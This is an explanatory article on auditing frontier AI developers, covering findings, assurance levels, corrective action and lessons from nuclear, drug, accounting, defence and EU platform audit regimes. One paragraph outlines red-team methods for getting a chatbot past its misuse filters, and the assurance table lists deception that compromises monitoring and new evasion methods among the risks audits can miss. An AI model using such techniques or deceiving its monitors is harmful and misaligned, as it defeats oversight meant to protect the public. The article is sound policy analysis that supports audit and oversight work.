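# Requiring measurable safety improvements after failed third-party audits of AI developers

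## What an audit is and what it means to fail one

In a third-party audit, a body independent of an organisation examines its systems or practices against stated criteria. Outside auditors have long checked company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have only begun to admit them. They do so voluntarily, though a legal duty starts in Illinois in 2028. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document pledging to work with an outside auditor or evaluator on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

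When an auditor finds a developer's practices deficient, the developer (the auditee) still has to find the cause, fix it and show an outside party that the fix holds. If a law requires audits but is vague about these steps, failing one has little consequence beyond embarrassment.

### Audits and the practices that resemble them

The proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process. A qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and gives assurance that the organisation's information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), distinguishes first-party audits, which an organisation runs on itself, from second-party audits, which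 it runs on its suppliers, and third-party audits, which include certification audits and audits required by law. An audit's criteria can be a published standard, a law or the organisation's own policies, but nobody has yet agreed on a sufficiently detailed set for frontier developers.

In one of the few AI audits, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first frontier AI audits and place it at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance.

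A model evaluation is narrower than an audit. Evaluators give a system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, did this with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. The resulting measurement becomes audit evidence once somebody compares it with a requirement, such as a limit in the developer's safety framework. A safety framework is the published document in which a developer states which severe risks it tracks and what it will do about them.

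In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for any way past a system's safeguards. A red team might disguise its requests, change languages or split a request into steps until a chatbot gives cyberattack instructions that its filters should have blocked. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep some of this work loosely structured, because a fixed procedure can miss new weaknesses. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but it provides little evidence about weaknesses the team did not test for.

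Inspection means looking directly at a place, an object or a record at a given moment. One proposal for AI is short-notice visits to a developer's physical facilities, where inspectors would test samples of its hardware for signs of tampering. Certification is a formal statement, usually based on an audit, that an organisation or product meets a standard. For AI developers, Brundage and colleagues propose certifications that lapse or drop a grade automatically when the developer makes a material change to its systems.

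These distinctions matter because a good result on one component can be misleading about the whole company. A developer may guard its public interface well but poorly protect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) on its internal servers. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the public safeguards. The company could therefore be unsafe even if every evaluation of its public product were accurate. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and it is their main reason for auditing companies as well as models.

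### The four parts of a finding

Auditors present their results as findings. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a lesson from a course in governmental auditing, explains that a finding can be favourable or unfavourable. The most useful template for an unfavourable finding comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, apply to audits of government programmes and do not bind auditors of AI companies, but their structure can easily be used for AI audits.

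GAO's *Requirements* for evidence and findings name four elements. The condition is the situation that exists, and the criteria describe the situation that ought to exist. The cause is the reason for the difference between them, and the effect is the result of that difference. The table applies these elements to an imaginary developer, and every figure in it is invented.

| Element | An invented finding about an AI developer |
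|---|---|
| Condition | In 3 of the 12 model releases examined, staff had tested the misuse filter on an earlier build than the one they shipped. |
| Criteria | The developer's safety framework requires a filter test on the exact build for release, and forbids release if more than 2% of prohibited cyberattack requests get through. |
| Cause | The release checklist had a box for "filter test done" but no field for the build number, and the deployment software let engineers alter the filter after the test. |
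| Effect | On one of the three builds, the auditor got 14% of prohibited requests past the filter. |

The count "3 of the 12" follows GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*, which tell auditors to relate the instances they found to the number of cases they examined, so that a reader can judge how common the fault is. The standards also tell auditors to limit their conclusions when they cannot project the result to other cases.

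Not every audit produces all four elements. Under GAO's rules, if the client has asked only whether the developer follows its framework, the condition alone may be a complete finding. Limiting the commission this way is a weakness for anyone who wants the audit to lead to improvement, because recommendations for corrective action depend on the cause. If nobody asks the auditor for the cause, the developer is left to work it out.

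### Degrees of failure

Auditors grade the deficiencies they find, and GAO's *Conducting the Engagement* lists three considerations for doing so: how large the impact could be, how likely it is, and the nature of the deficiency, including whether it arose from fraud or misconduct. Auditors weigh deficiencies both individually and together, so several small ones can add up to a large one.

In the invented case, a missing signature on a filter test would be a minor fault if staff had run the test on the right build. In what GAO calls an examination, auditors use their judgement about whether and how to tell the auditee about lesser weaknesses in internal control. They must include the serious ones, which GAO calls "significant deficiencies" and "material weaknesses", in the report. The untested releases in the table would clearly be serious, given the 14%.

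A developer fails an audit if the overall conclusion is adverse or if at least one serious failed finding remains unresolved. An adverse conclusion means the auditor has judged that the developer does not, in general, do what the criteria require. One serious finding does not always lead to an adverse conclusion, because the rest of the developer's practice may be sound.

Readers of a published audit may never learn that the auditor first reached a negative finding. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors and developers to collaborate actively, with the possibility that developers fix problems before publication. This is good for safety and gives developers a reason to act quickly. But a company could then have a clean public report either because it had no serious faults or because it fixed them in time, and outsiders can tell which only if the report lists the repaired findings.

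Sometimes the auditor cannot obtain enough evidence to conclude anything. GAO treats evidence as insufficient or inappropriate when, among other things, relying on it carries an unacceptably high risk of a wrong conclusion. Auditors should not use such evidence to support a conclusion. They can look for corroboration elsewhere, narrow the scope of the audit, disclose the limitation, or report it as a finding.

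SecureBio's work on Astra shows how easily such a shortage arises, although it was an evaluation and not an audit. OpenAI had agreed to five business days, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, but it then received only four. Its disclosure notes that under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A clean result would therefore have been limited evidence of safety, though none of this suggests that Astra was dangerous.

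Counting an inconclusive audit as a pass would be a mistake, because finding no fault is weak evidence that none exists when the audit was unlikely to catch it. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of developers have a certain serious fault, and that auditors never report the fault where it is absent. If an audit catches the fault nine times in ten, a developer with a clean result has about a 4% chance of having it (0.03 ÷ 0.73). If the audit is so short or so restricted that it catches the fault only one time in five, the chance after a clean result is still about 26% (0.24 ÷ 0.94), only slightly below the original 30%.

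The auditee also controls much of the auditor's access. If a lack of evidence counted in its favour, a developer with something to hide would have an incentive to delay documents and shorten the visit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit report to state what the auditor left out and why, including any denial of access. GAO requires auditors to document restrictions on access to records and their effect on the conclusions. An inconclusive audit does not prove a fault either, so the auditor needs more time or access to settle the question.

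### Correction and corrective action

A correction removes the particular fault that the auditor found, while corrective action removes its cause so that the fault does not recur. In the invented case, the developer would make a correction by testing the three builds properly and restoring the filter on the one that let 14% of requests through. It could do that in days, but nothing would prevent a fourth untested release, because the checklist and the deployment software would be unchanged. Corrective action would add the build number to the checklist and make the software block any release whose build differs from the one that staff tested.

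The right corrective action depends on where the control broke down. GAO distinguishes deficiencies of design, implementation and operation. The invented checklist has a design deficiency because staff could fill it in perfectly and still ship an untested build. If the developer had designed a good checklist but installed it wrongly in its release system, the deficiency would be in implementation. If the checklist had been good and properly installed, but the person using it lacked the authority to stop a release, the deficiency would be in operation, and redesigning the form would not help. The auditor would see the same three untested builds in each case, so a plan based on the condition alone can fix the wrong thing.

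A correction is also easier to demonstrate than the removal of its cause. One test on one build can show that the filter works again, but to show that the cause is gone, the developer needs a series of later releases in which the fault could have come back and did not.

### How much a pass is worth: the AI Assurance Levels

The auditor's time, access and methods limit how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make that limit explicit.

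| Level | Time | Main access | What can still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a small number of months | Queries to several versions of one system; a limited set of internal documents; interviews with key staff; written statements by the company | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems or training runs; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use and past incidents; interviews across departments | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment |
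| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; relevant internal communications; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

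At AAL-1, a typical favourable conclusion would be that the auditor queried the system for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This describes only what the auditor found when testing one product, and the auditor has accepted most of the company's statements without verifying them. At AAL-3, the auditor could state that it sees all major training runs as they happen and that the accounts of computing use rule out a hidden run above an agreed size. That conclusion is about the company, and it rests mostly on what the auditor observed directly, which GAO ranks as generally more reliable than what an auditor learns indirectly.

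In the invented filter case, an auditor at AAL-1 would probably receive twelve completed checklists and see nothing wrong. At AAL-2, auditors check that the model they examine is the one in use, so they would have a fair chance of noticing the mismatch in any release they sampled. At AAL-3, automated monitoring should flag the change to the filter soon after an engineer makes it.

A low level of assurance casts far more doubt on a pass than on a failure. If an auditor gets 14% of prohibited requests through a filter in the first week, the filter has a real fault, and two more years of access would not change that.

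AAL-1 roughly matches the best current practice, though Brundage and colleagues concede that such work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. They recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they estimated that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027, given prompt investment. Their rough guess is that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000–$600,000 and that the top two levels would each cost several million dollars a year.

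An audit needs more than greater access to reach a higher level. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access, which goes well beyond a few weeks of queries. NPR noted that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools. AAL-3 would require payment to come from a source other than the auditee.

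### From finding to closure

After an audit finds a fault, the work should follow a fixed order. The auditor records the finding, its evidence and its seriousness. The auditee carries out a root-cause analysis, a structured inquiry into why the fault arose and why existing controls missed it, and then writes a remediation plan that commits it to actions, owners, deadlines and targets. The plan includes an acceptance test for the fix, set in advance. In the invented case, the test might require ten consecutive releases with matching build numbers and no more than 2% of prohibited requests getting through. The auditee makes the fix, and the auditor or another independent body then performs follow-up verification, checking that the auditee took the corrective action and that it worked. If it worked, the auditor formally closes the finding. If it did not, the auditee looks for the cause again,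 or the matter escalates to people with more power over the developer, such as its board or a regulator. If management does not assess a reported deficiency and then either correct it or conclude that it needs no correction, GAO lists that failure as a control deficiency in itself, so an auditee that ignores a finding can receive a second one.

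## How established audit regimes handle a failed finding

Regulators and certification bodies in other industries have handled failed findings for decades. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI auditing should borrow from nuclear energy, aviation, accounting and pharmaceuticals, where an independent body keeps standards from merely reflecting industry practice. It adds that examining a finished drug or reactor is not enough to tell whether it is safe, so outsiders have to oversee how the company made it.

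The six regimes below differ mainly in what the auditee stands to lose. In two, the auditee can lose a certificate. In two others, the main pressure comes from publicity, and in the last two, a government agency can stop the work.

### Certification to an ISO standard

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control some part of its work, such as quality or information security. Private certification bodies audit these systems under the standard ISO/IEC 17021-1, and the audited organisation normally pays. The rules described here are from the standard's 2015 edition.

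The auditor classes each failed finding (a "nonconformity") as major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and as minor otherwise. Several minor nonconformities on the same point can count as a major one if together they show a systemic failure.

The auditee must then analyse the cause and describe the correction and corrective action it has taken or plans to take. Under the standard, the certification body sets the deadline. The auditor may not suggest the cause or the solution, since they would later be checking their own advice. By contrast, GAO auditors can include the cause in the finding.

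A certification body must verify the corrective action for every major nonconformity before it grants a certificate. If it cannot do so within six months of the end of an initial audit, it must repeat the main stage of that audit. For a minor nonconformity, the auditee needs only an acceptable plan, and the auditor looks at the results on a later visit. These visits take place at least once a calendar year within a three-year cycle. The certification body can verify corrective action by reading documents that the auditee sends, and it visits the site only where necessary.

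A certified organisation that persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements faces suspension, which makes the certificate temporarily invalid. Suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the organisation has not resolved the problem by then, the certification body withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. The weak point is that the certification body is a private company deciding how long to wait and when to suspend its own customer.

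### CMMC: a minimum score and 180 days

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) leaves much less to judgement. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, runs it for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Under the rule in the government's online regulations (eCFR), a Level 2 contractor must meet 110 security requirements, and on the certification route a private assessor tests whether it does. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, which government assessors test.

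The assessor scores each requirement as met or not met and subtracts points for each unmet one, with larger deductions for more important requirements. Under the scoring rules in the eCFR, for example, a contractor loses five points if it does not encrypt the protected information, and three if its encryption lacks federal validation.

A contractor that falls short can still obtain a conditional status. CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, a copy of the relevant section of the rule, lists the conditions for Level 2:

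- The score divided by the number of requirements must be at least 0.8, which means 88 points out of 110.
- Each unmet requirement must be worth only one point, except that encryption without federal validation may also wait.
- Six named requirements may never wait. They include a written system security plan, escorts for visitors and control of physical access.

Five of those six also belong to Level 1, the basic tier of the programme, which allows no deferral of anything.

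Under the second condition, a high score does not make up for one serious fault. A contractor that fails 22 one-point requirements scores 88 and can qualify, while one that fails a single five-point requirement scores 105 and cannot. This is a sensible rule for any audit where a single weakness can let an attacker in.

Under CMMC, missing evidence also does not count in the contractor's favor. If the contractor has no up-to-date security plan, the assessor records that the assessment could not be completed.

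Conditional status comes with a remediation plan, called a plan of action and milestones. Within 180 days of the date of its conditional status, the contractor must fix every unmet requirement, and an assessor must test the fixes and post the results to a government database. Any wait for an assessor therefore shortens the time left for repairs. Final status lasts three years from the conditional date, so a contractor gains no extra time by making repairs slowly.

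If the contractor misses the deadline, its conditional status expires, and it cannot win further contracts that require that level until it earns a new status. The consequences for its existing contracts are less certain, because the rule refers only to "standard contractual remedies". The department can award a contract to a company with conditional status (Federal Register, 2025), so the government accepts small known faults for up to six months.

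The closeout assessment covers only the requirements that the contractor failed the first time. This keeps it short, but the assessor could miss a repair that broke something else. The rule does take other requirements into account when a contractor submits late evidence. A contractor can ask for a second look at a failed requirement during the assessment and for ten business days afterwards, as long as the findings report has not gone out and the new evidence does not undermine a requirement already scored as met. Faults that the contractor resolves in this window need never appear as failures.

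To protect the evidence after closure, the contractor must keep its files for six years and record a cryptographic hash of each one, a digital fingerprint that reveals any later alteration. The department can still send its own assessors, whose results override the existing status.

On July 13, 2026, the Department of War suspended most independent checking by halting Phase II of the programme, which was due to begin on November 10 and would have made third-party assessments mandatory. Apart from some government-led assessments, contractors now assess themselves, and those with a plan of action also carry out the closeout assessment that decides whether they have fixed their faults. The minimum score and the 180-day limit still apply.

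The Pentagon paused its cyber audit rule mainly because of cost and delay. According to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*, suppliers reported compliance costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for auditors, and some were reconsidering defence work altogether. The head of one five-person company told a congressional hearing that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside assessor and any fixes needed to pass. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, which reported the hearing on November 18, described the pause as still in force.

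The department has not decided what will replace the suspended phase. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants a more dynamic programme that depends less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that by late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps.

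Frontier developers could pay such fees far more easily than a five-person machine shop. The shortage of assessors is more relevant to them, since Brundage and colleagues list the need to quickly expand the supply of qualified audit providers among the most urgent problems for frontier AI auditing. A strict deadline for follow-up verification does little good if no auditor is available to do it.

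### The PCAOB: twelve months to avoid publication

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress created it through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

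A PCAOB inspection report has a public part and a part that starts out confidential. The public part describes individual audits in which the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence. The confidential part contains criticisms of the firm's quality control, meaning the internal routines that should have prevented such audits. Under the Act, the Board publishes these criticisms unless the firm addresses them to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report's date. A firm that disagrees with the Board's decision can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission to review it.

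The firm has to show the Board what it has changed, and the Board judges whether that is enough. In guidance from 2006, the Board explained that a favourable decision reflects substantial progress made in good faith and does not necessarily mean the firm has fully cured the defect. The Board does not set an acceptance test in advance, such as a specific reduction in the number of deficient audits.

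This arrangement gives the firm a strong reason to act within the year, because otherwise clients and investors would read the criticisms. But they cannot see them during that year, or ever if the firm satisfies the Board. In October 2011, the Board published quality-control criticisms of Deloitte from a report dated May 2008, more than three years after the firm learned of them. It was the first time the Board had done this to one of the four largest firms.

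Publication is also the only penalty that follows directly from missing the deadline. To fine a firm or revoke its registration, the Board has to open a separate disciplinary case.

Keeping findings secret in exchange for repairs would have some appeal for AI, since the details of an unrepaired security weakness could help an attacker. It would be much less suitable for a fault that endangers the public during the 12 months allowed for repair. An AI audit regime could compromise by dividing its reports as the PCAOB does, publishing the particular failures at once and holding back criticism of internal routines.

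### The Digital Services Act: comply or explain

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) relies on publicity from the start. Article 37 requires very large online platforms and search engines, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. The auditor must work to a reasonable level of assurance, according to a summary of the audit rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. If the audit opinion is not "positive", the auditor adds operational recommendations.

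The platform then has one month from receiving the recommendations to adopt an audit implementation report. According to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a copy of the relevant chapter, the report must set out the measures the platform will take to follow the recommendations. If the platform does not follow a recommendation, it must justify that decision and describe any alternative measures it has taken to address the non-compliance.

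The one-month deadline is short compared with those in the other regimes, but the platform only has to produce a document by then. The platform may still be carrying out the measures, and Article 37 sets no date by which they must work. It also does not provide for a separate follow-up visit or a formal closure, so the natural check is the next annual audit, which may come most of a year later.

Letting a platform refuse a recommendation is justified because auditors can be wrong about what would fix a complicated system, and the platform may know a better remedy. A written refusal also gives a regulator something definite to challenge. But the platform can refuse without anyone first approving its reasons.

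Both documents go to the European Commission and the national regulator. EU Reporter's *Digital economy* notes that platforms must publish them within three months and that mandatory templates make the reports of different services comparable. The Commission can investigate a platform and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. A bad audit does not automatically lead to an investigation or a fine. The recitals of the detailed audit regulation, on EUR-Lex, describe audits as one of several sources that can inform supervision.

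Nineteen providers published the first round of DSA audit reports at the end of 2024. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises that round but credits it with some useful disclosures, including the compliance benchmarks that platforms had set for themselves. Publishing these benchmarks lets readers see how demanding they are. However, self-set benchmarks make improvement hard to measure, because a platform's results can get better from one year to the next either because its practice improved or because the benchmark got easier.

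In the second round, X (2025) published an audit covering August 24, 2024 to June 30, 2025, with an appendix that lists each test procedure, its timing and its result. The auditor adopted the report on September 1, 2025, and X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2025) is dated the same month. X responded quickly, but a fault from the start of the audited period would have been about a year old by then.

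### Drug and device inspections: from Form 483 to the courts

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends its own inspectors into factories that make drugs and medical devices. An inspector who sees apparent violations lists them on a Form 483 and gives it to management at the end of the visit. The form is not the agency's final judgement. The company has no legal duty to answer it, but has a strong reason to reply within 15 business days, because under a 2009 policy the FDA generally considers replies that arrive by then before deciding whether to send a warning letter.

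The FDA sends a warning letter to tell a company that the agency considers it to be in violation of the law. The agency normally asks for a written reply within 15 working days. The company must describe what it has corrected and how it will prevent a recurrence, with a timetable for anything unfinished. The FDA publishes these letters, and customers and investors read them.

For device makers, the regulations also specify what a proper repair involves. Since February 2026 they have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires a manufacturer to find the cause of a fault, act on it, check that the action does not harm the device's safety or performance, and review whether it was effective. Manufacturers must also act to prevent faults that have not yet occurred. The check for harm covers what CMMC's narrow reassessment misses, because the manufacturer has to consider what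 its repair might have broken.

The FDA closes the matter with a close-out letter, which it issues only after the company has made the corrections and the agency has verified them, usually in a follow-up inspection. The agency can still act against the company if inspectors find new violations later.

If the company fails to correct the problems, the FDA can ask a court to order the seizure of products or to forbid production. Many such cases end in a consent decree, an agreement between the company and the government that a judge enters as a court order. In April 2024, for instance, Philips Respironics agreed to a decree that restricted the production and sale of new sleep-apnoea machines at several US facilities until it met certain requirements, and that required it to hire independent experts.

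After a Form 483, a company can keep producing unless the FDA acts. A consent decree that halts production shifts the burden to the company, which must stay closed until it satisfies the agency. The FDA has wide discretion over when to move from one step to the next, and it doesn't take a company to court after a fixed number of failed inspections. That discretion lets the agency weigh a shortage of a needed drug against a fault in the factory, but it also makes the consequences harder for a company to predict.

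### The nuclear action matrix

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) removed much of that discretion from its oversight of power reactors in 2000. Its action matrix sets in advance how the agency will respond as a plant's performance worsens. An executive order in May 2025 required the NRC to revise the oversight process, and the rules below are those in place at that time.

Inspection findings are one of the two kinds of information the matrix uses. The NRC grades them by their importance for safety as green, white, yellow or red. For many reactor faults, the grade depends on how much the fault added to the estimated risk of damage to the reactor core. A white finding means the fault added between one in a million and one in 100,000 per year, and the threshold for each further colour is ten times higher.

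The other kind is performance indicators, which are measurements that the plant reports. One counts unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. The indicator turns white above three shutdowns and yellow above six.

| Column of the matrix | Typical trigger | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All inputs green | Normal inspections |
| 2 | One or two white inputs | A supplemental inspection of the causes and the repairs |
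| 3 | One yellow input, or three white ones in the same area | A broader inspection that independently checks how far the problem extends |
| 4 | One red input, several yellow ones, or a long-running problem | A diagnostic inspection across the plant, usually with a letter that records the operator's commitments; the NRC can also issue a formal order |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The plant may not operate |

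After a white finding, the plant's operator investigates the root cause, takes corrective action, and tells the NRC when it is ready for inspection. The inspectors check whether the operator understands the cause, has looked for the same fault elsewhere in the plant, and has done enough to prevent a recurrence. If they are not satisfied, the finding stays open and continues to count in the matrix, however old it is.

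The escalation still involves some judgment. People grade each inspection finding, and operators often contest the grade because it has large consequences. Senior NRC officials can also approve a documented departure from the matrix. But the default response is fixed, and an official who wants to be more lenient has to give reasons in writing. In the FDA's system, officials have to take an extra step to be stricter.

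The matrix depends on decades of experience with a fairly stable technology. Engineers can estimate how much a broken pump adds to the risk of core damage because they have detailed models of reactors and long records of how pumps fail. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate how much a weak misuse filter adds to the risk of a catastrophe. An AI regulator could copy the fixed series of escalating responses, but for now it would have to use judgement to decide which response each finding warrants.

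### The six regimes compared

The table gives the main route for each regime. For CMMC, this is the Level 2 third-party route, which the July 2026 suspension affects.

| Regime | What the auditee owes, and by when | Who checks the repair | What follows if it fails | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Cause analysis and corrective action, by a date the certification body sets | The certification body | Suspension, then withdrawal or a narrower scope | Whether the certificate is valid |
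| CMMC | Repairs and a passed reassessment within 180 days | A private assessor | Conditional status expires; no new contracts at that level | No public report; results go to government databases |
| PCAOB | Proof of remedial work within 12 months | The PCAOB | The quality-control criticisms become public | Faults in individual audits at once; quality-control criticisms only after failure |
| DSA | An implementation report within one month | The next annual audit; the Commission if it chooses | A possible investigation and fine | The audit and implementation reports, within three months |
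| FDA | A written reply within 15 working days of a warning letter | The FDA, usually by inspecting again | Seizure, injunction or consent decree, at the agency's choice | Warning letters and close-out letters |
| NRC | Root-cause analysis and corrective action before a supplemental inspection | NRC inspectors | Deeper inspections and, at the end, shutdown | Most findings, the indicators and the plant's place in the matrix |

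The deadlines in the table apply to different things, so they are not directly comparable. The DSA allows a month and the FDA 15 working days for a written reply, while CMMC's 180 days cover the repair and its verification. A law that gave an AI developer "30 days to respond" to a failed audit could be quite demanding if the developer had to deliver a working safeguard, or require almost nothing if a letter were enough. The safest arrangement would probably set an early deadline for a repair plan and a later one for passing a test.

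The DSA requires the audit to be published whatever the platform does next, so outsiders can compare the finding with the response. The PCAOB withholds part of its criticism and publishes it only if the firm fails to fix the problems. This threat works only once for each set of criticisms, and after publication, further pressure has to come from disciplinary cases or later inspections.

The regimes also accept different kinds of proof that a problem has been fixed. A written implementation report is enough under the DSA, and documents are enough for a minor ISO nonconformity. CMMC's third-party route requires a fresh assessment, and the FDA and the NRC usually send inspectors back. Documents are cheaper and faster, but they are poor evidence that a developer has fixed a fault like the one in the invented filter case, where three releases went untested despite twelve completed checklists.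 The developer could send the auditor a redesigned checklist that was just as easy to fill in wrongly.

Escalation is most automatic in CMMC, where conditional status expires on a set date, and in the NRC's matrix, where the grade of a finding largely determines the response. The PCAOB's publication rule is automatic once the Board has decided that the firm fell short. ISO certification, the FDA and the DSA leave more to the judgement of the body in charge. Discretion allows for unusual cases, but it also gives a powerful auditee room to negotiate. The history of CMMC suggests that when an automatic rule is too costly for many auditees at once, the government may suspend the whole scheme.

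Very few of these rules require a measured outcome to improve. The NRC's performance indicators are the clearest case. A plant with too many emergency shutdowns must reduce their number to return its indicator to green, and rewriting its procedures is not enough. CMMC's score counts the security controls in place but doesn't directly measure whether attackers break in less often. ISO certification, the FDA and the NRC's inspection findings require a completed action that somebody judges effective. The PCAOB accepts sufficient progress, and by the DSA's first deadline a company only has to state its measures or its reasons for refusing them.

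In the invented filter case, the developer could satisfy the DSA's one-month rule by promising a new checklist, and a certification body by showing the checklist in use. Under an approach like CMMC's, an assessor would confirm that the deployment software now blocks a mismatched build. Only a rule like the NRC's indicators would keep the finding open until the share of prohibited requests getting through had fallen to 2% or less and stayed there in the later releases.

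## Who sets the criteria for auditing AI developers

The 2% limit that the hypothetical developer exceeded came from its own safety framework. Without that limit, the auditor could still have reported that 14% of prohibited requests got past the filter, but it would have had nothing to compare the figure with and so no grounds for a finding of failure.

In most of the regimes described above, someone other than the auditee writes the requirements. The NRC decides how many emergency shutdowns turn an indicator white, and a defence contractor cannot remove any of its 110 security requirements. Frontier developers have no equivalent list. Several bodies have published or are drafting criteria, but no set is both widely accepted and detailed enough to determine whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

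Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a company against its own stated safety and security policies, applicable regulations, and industry best practices. They also want auditors to be free to set their own metrics and criteria, so that an audit does more than confirm an approach the company picked. That freedom would help where a framework has gaps, but the results would be hard to defend in a dispute. A developer that failed a test the auditor had devised that month could fairly object that it had no way of knowing about the test, and that another auditor might have given it a pass.

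### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

California already makes the largest developers write criteria for themselves. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess risk thresholds and apply safeguards, and must review it at least once a year. They must also comply with it, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the law lets them decide how much to commit to in the framework.

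*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 trusts frontier companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it because they hold much of the technical expertise, while government bodies verify their claims. Singer and colleagues worry that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies and that waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. They hope SB 53 will produce the evidence for better rules, and they do not think it should be the final policy. One member of the writing group, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, which develops frontier models.

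A framework is more useful to an auditor when the developer has written it precisely. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model with "High" capability. An auditor could test part of this requirement by checking whether OpenAI had classified the model before release and whether the safeguards were running at release. But if testers got 14% of prohibited requests past the safeguards, OpenAI and the auditor could disagree about whether the protection was sufficient, and the requirement would not settle the disagreement.

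This gives developers a reason to be vague. A company can miss a promised 2% limit, but it can nearly always argue that it kept a promise of "appropriate" protection. Audits could strengthen this incentive if customers and journalists counted failed findings without looking at how demanding the criteria were.

### Changing the framework instead of the filter

A developer that writes its own criteria can also avoid a repeat failure by loosening the criteria instead of fixing the fault. In the invented case, it could raise the limit in its framework from 2% to 15%. The filter would still let 14% of prohibited requests through, but the next auditor would record no failure because 14% is under the new limit. This would be neither a correction nor a corrective action, because both the fault and its cause would remain. The change would be harder to spot if the developer replaced the number with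 a phrase such as "protection in line with industry practice".

Anthropic's 2026 revision of its safety framework shows how much a developer can change on its own authority, although the company did not present the change as a response to an audit. The first version, the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, committed Anthropic to pause training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment for cases where Anthropic has no significant lead over its competitors.

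One of Anthropic's reasons was that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic also said that the science of evaluation was too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed some of the policy's capability thresholds. Its other reasons were that the strongest security measures were probably beyond what any company could achieve alone and that governments had been slow to act.

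These are serious reasons, and the one about competition supports having someone other than developers set the criteria. A company that pauses to repair its safeguards falls behind rivals that keep going, but it would fall behind much less if the same rule bound them all. Immature evaluations, however, would be as much of a problem for an outside rule-maker as they were for Anthropic.

The revision made Anthropic's policy harder to audit in one respect and easier in another. An auditor can check fairly directly whether a company paused when its safeguards were inadequate, although people may disagree about what counts as "adequate". Whether the company had a significant lead over its competitors is much harder to establish, because the auditor would need to know what other companies had built but not yet released. But Anthropic also committed to regular risk reports and a published roadmap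 of safety goals, which give an auditor more to check.

In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI similarly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Those conditions are useful, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

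SB 53 offers some protection against unannounced changes. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Outsiders can then compare the two versions and criticise the reasons. But the developer doesn't need anyone's approval, and a weak justification still satisfies the rule.

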